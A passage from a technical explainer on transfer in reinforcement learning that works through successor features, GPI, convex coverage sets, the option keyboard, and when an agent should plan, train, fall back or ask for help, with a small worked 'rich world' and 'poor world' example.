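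On long tasks in simulated mazes and with a robot arm that moves cubes, this gave an average relative improvement of 89 percent over GPI and 201 percent over planning with single actions. A policy's success rate alone did not reliably predict how useful it would be in a plan. With two cubes, one type of policy succeeded 15 percent of the time alone and 97 percent with planning, while another went from 76 to 77 percent. *World Action Planner* (2026) describes a similar use of planning, in which a robot moves to a position from which its existing policy can finish the next part of the job.

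Planning over policies would not help in the rich world with the original library. Neither stored policy enters the third loop from the hallway, so every plan that takes C and then follows stored policies is worth at most 4.5. The agent would have to plan over actions there or learn a new policy.

### Training the missing policy

An agent that plans has to search again in every state, so training a policy may take less computation overall for a task that comes up often. Under Nemecek and Parr's rule, the agent trains on whichever task triggers the alarm. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) instead choose the training tasks in advance, aiming for a library that needs no further additions.

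Such a library is called a convex coverage set. It contains an optimal policy for every task vector whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1. In terms of successor features, averaged over the start states, it is

{ψ^π : for some w, ψ^π·w ≥ ψ^π′·w for every policy π′}.

In the rich world, the set consists of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (7.2, 7.2). The third belongs to the policy that takes the detour. That policy is best for any task (x, 1 − x) with x between 0.28 and 0.72. In the poor world, the detour is never worth taking, and the two original policies already form a complete set.

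GPI over a complete set is optimal for all of these tasks, because the set contains an optimal policy for each task and GPI does at least as well as every policy in the set.

This guarantee concerns the average over start states. GPI cannot beat the optimum from any state, so if it matches the optimum on average, it must match it from every possible start state and every state the agent goes on to reach. The guarantee does not cover other states. Suppose someone moves the agent from the poor world to the start of a rich world that it could not have reached by itself. Its two policies were a complete set in the poor world, but GPI now loses 2.2 on the task (0.5, 0.5). The guarantee also does not cover tasks with penalties, unless the features include a sign-reversed copy of each original feature.

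Alegre and colleagues built the set by adapting an algorithm called optimistic linear support. It first trains on the tasks that reward a single feature. It then finds the corner weights, which are the task vectors where the best stored policy changes. For each corner, it computes the bracket, using the linear program for the upper limit. It trains next on the corner with the largest certified gap.

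Checking only the corners is enough to bound the gap for every task. With two features, a single stored policy is best between neighbouring corners, and its value there is a straight line. The optimal value is convex, so the difference between the optimal value and the policy's value is also convex and is largest at one of the two corners. The certified gap is also convex between corners, so if it is at most 1 at every corner, it is at most 1 for every task.

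In the rich world, the two original policies have one corner, at (0.5, 0.5), where the lower limit is 5 and the upper limit is 10. Training on this task produces the detour policy. The task (0.6, 0.4) equals 0.8 × (0.5, 0.5) + 0.2 × (1, 0), so its upper limit is now 0.8 × 7.2 + 0.2 × 10 = 7.76, and its lower limit is 7.2. The ratio in Nemecek and Parr's rule is 0.56/7.2 = 0.078, so the task passes if the threshold is 0.1.

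| Training tasks in the rich world | Bracket for (0.6, 0.4) | Largest certified gap on any task |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 6 to 10 | 5 |
| The same, plus (0.5, 0.5) | 7.2 to 7.76 | 1.23 |
| The same, plus (0.72, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.72) | 7.2 to 7.2 | 0 |

The library is complete after the first addition, but the agent cannot prove it yet. At the new corner (0.72, 0.28), the bracket is 7.2 to 8.43 and the ratio is 0.17, which would set off a false alarm. Training on this corner and its mirror image finds no better policy, but it lowers the upper limits until they meet the lower ones.

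In the poor world, the warning is a false alarm, and training on (0.5, 0.5) finds no better policy. But if the agent records the optimal value of 5, the bracket's upper and lower bounds become equal for every task, so this one training run prevents all later false alarms.

On a simulated two-joint arm with four targets, the algorithm solved the test tasks after five rounds of training. The alternatives, including training on random tasks, still fell slightly short after fifteen rounds. In the four-room grid, a method that always trains on the task with the lowest value under the current library performed best for the first five rounds and then stopped improving.

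A convex coverage set often grows exponentially with the number of reward features, so training every policy in it may be impractical.

### Getting by with fewer policies

The option keyboard, which Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2019, gets more out of each stored policy by changing the weights from state to state:

π(s) = argmax over a of [ max over i of ψ^{πᵢ}(s, a)·ω(s) ].

A learned meta-policy chooses the weights ω(s), which can differ from the task vector and can be negative. At the start of the rich world, with weights (−0.71, −0.71), A and B each score −7.1. C scores higher, at −6.4, because the hallway delays the penalized features by one step, so the agent takes C. In the hallway, with weights (0.71, 0.71), the third loop scores 11.3 and the other loops 7.1, so the agent enters the third loop and earns 7.2. The agent needs no new base policy, and either of the two original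 policies would be enough alone, compared with three in the convex coverage set.

The agent still has to train the meta-policy. The scores are also no longer estimates of the return. For example, C is worth 7.2 on the task but scores −6.4. A monitor therefore cannot use these scores as the lower limit of a bracket and has to evaluate the composed policy separately.

Alegre and colleagues (2025) worked out which base policies an option keyboard needs. Their algorithm trains the meta-policy on a set of tasks and then checks its choices one step ahead, much as the Bellman residual test does. If some action is worth more than the meta-policy's choice in that state, the current base policies cannot produce an optimal policy, and the algorithm adds a new base policy. The test assumes that training has converged, since an undertrained meta-policy would fail it too. If training always finds an optimal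 policy where one exists, the final library never has more policies than the convex coverage set, and the keyboard solves every task that the set does.

The keyboard can also solve tasks whose rewards are not weighted sums of the features, provided that in each state the best action is also optimal for some weighted sum. In a grid with two kinds of item, an agent using the keyboard learned to collect every item of one kind before touching the other, a task that an agent learning from scratch failed to solve.

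Other non-linear tasks still cannot be solved this way. Suppose four actions end an episode with features (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), and only the fourth action earns a reward. Its features are the average of the other three actions' features, so under any non-zero weights, at least one of those actions scores higher. Alegre and colleagues prove with a similar example that even a complete convex coverage set would not help.

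In a simulated mining-cart task with three features, the method came close to optimal with two or three base policies. In a robot-arm task with two to eight features, its lead over the 2022 algorithm grew with the number of features, even though it used half of its training experience to train the meta-policy.

### Stopping, falling back or asking

Stopping makes sense only where doing nothing is safe, and it gives up everything the agent would have earned. An agent that stops at the start of the rich world loses 7.2 to avoid a loss of 2.2. The agent should carry on if the lower limit of the bracket guarantees it more than stopping would.

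The agent can also fall back on a familiar policy, such as the best stored one. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) tested a fallback for changed dynamics. A simulated robot had a baseline policy and two expert policies, one trained with a torso three times the normal mass and the other with a torso five times the normal mass. It returned to the baseline when conditions seemed to suit neither expert. With low friction or doubled damping, it used the baseline about 99 percent of the time and lost less than 1 percent of its return.

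When its torso had twice the normal mass, the robot used the experts 70 percent of the time and earned 36. The baseline earned 40, a difference well within the noise. In the friction and damping tests, the baseline had earned over 900. Falling back to the baseline would have avoided a poor choice of expert, but the robot would still have performed very badly.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of agents built on language models, divides asking for help into deferral, where someone else makes the decision, and clarification, where the agent asks a question and stays in control. According to the survey, timely deferral is worth more when early mistakes are irreversible. They are irreversible in the rich world, where the agent has to ask before it enters the A loop.

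A question is worth asking only if the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the drawbacks of asking. Suppose the agent thinks the rich and poor worlds are equally likely and can ask which one it is in. With the answer, it earns 7.2 in the rich world and 5 in the poor one, an average of 6.1. GPI earns 5 in both, so the answer is worth 1.1 to an agent that would otherwise use GPI. An agent that would otherwise gamble on C earns 7.2 or 4.5, an average of 5.85, so the answer is worth only 0.25 to it.

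Knowing when to ask for help has proved difficult in practice. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to give control to a simulated expert, with a penalty for using the expert. The tests covered 19 environments, and the agents had not encountered the expert or the test conditions during training. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random, at a frequency tuned in advance, did surprisingly well. Signals based on the agent's own action probabilities beat a detector of unfamiliar inputs in ten environments. In about half of the environments, a policy trained under the test conditions did much better, so the signals could be improved considerably. The comparison did not include performance bounds, and random asking would be a good baseline for testing them.

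*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simple rule for asking for help can work even when mistakes are permanent. Before taking an action in an unfamiliar state, the agent checks whether a mentor has chosen the same action in a similar state. If not, it asks the mentor. The number of questions and the total reward lost relative to the mentor both grow more slowly than the number of steps. The proof assumes that the mentor's choice in one state is nearly as good in similar states.

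Both totals grow like T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Leaving out constant factors, a million steps would need about 32,000 questions with one dimension and 530,000 with ten. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. If the description of a state includes the task vector, the rule also resembles an alarm based on distance to earlier tasks, which cannot distinguish the rich world from the poor one.

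### Matching the response to the cause

| Cause of the alarm | What can help | What does not help |
|---|---|---|
| No stored policy suits the task | Planning over actions, or a new policy | Falling back on a stored policy |
| The bound is loose | Another look-ahead, or a training run that lowers the upper limit | Handing over control |
| Stored values are wrong | Evaluating the policies again, or planning with an accurate model | Adding a policy and keeping the wrong values |
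| The dynamics have changed | A new model and new policies, or handing over control | Planning with the old model |
| The task contradicts itself | Asking the user | Planning or training |
| A reward feature is missing | Asking the user, then adding the feature | Planning or training on the encoded task |

When a reward feature is missing, the fixes for a poor library can make things worse. Suppose the third loop in the rich world makes noise that the agent's owner would count as −1 per step, but no feature represents the noise. On the intended task, the loop is worth 8 − 10 = −2 from the hallway, or −1.8 from the start. GPI misses the loop and earns 5. An agent that plans one step ahead, trains on (0.5, 0.5) or uses an option keyboard will find the loop and earn −1.8, even though its suboptimality gap on the encoded task will be zero.

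The owner can reveal the missing penalty by scoring what the agent did, as with the noisy household robot. Once the agent has a feature for noise and has evaluated its stored policies on that feature, it can determine whether it needs a new policy.
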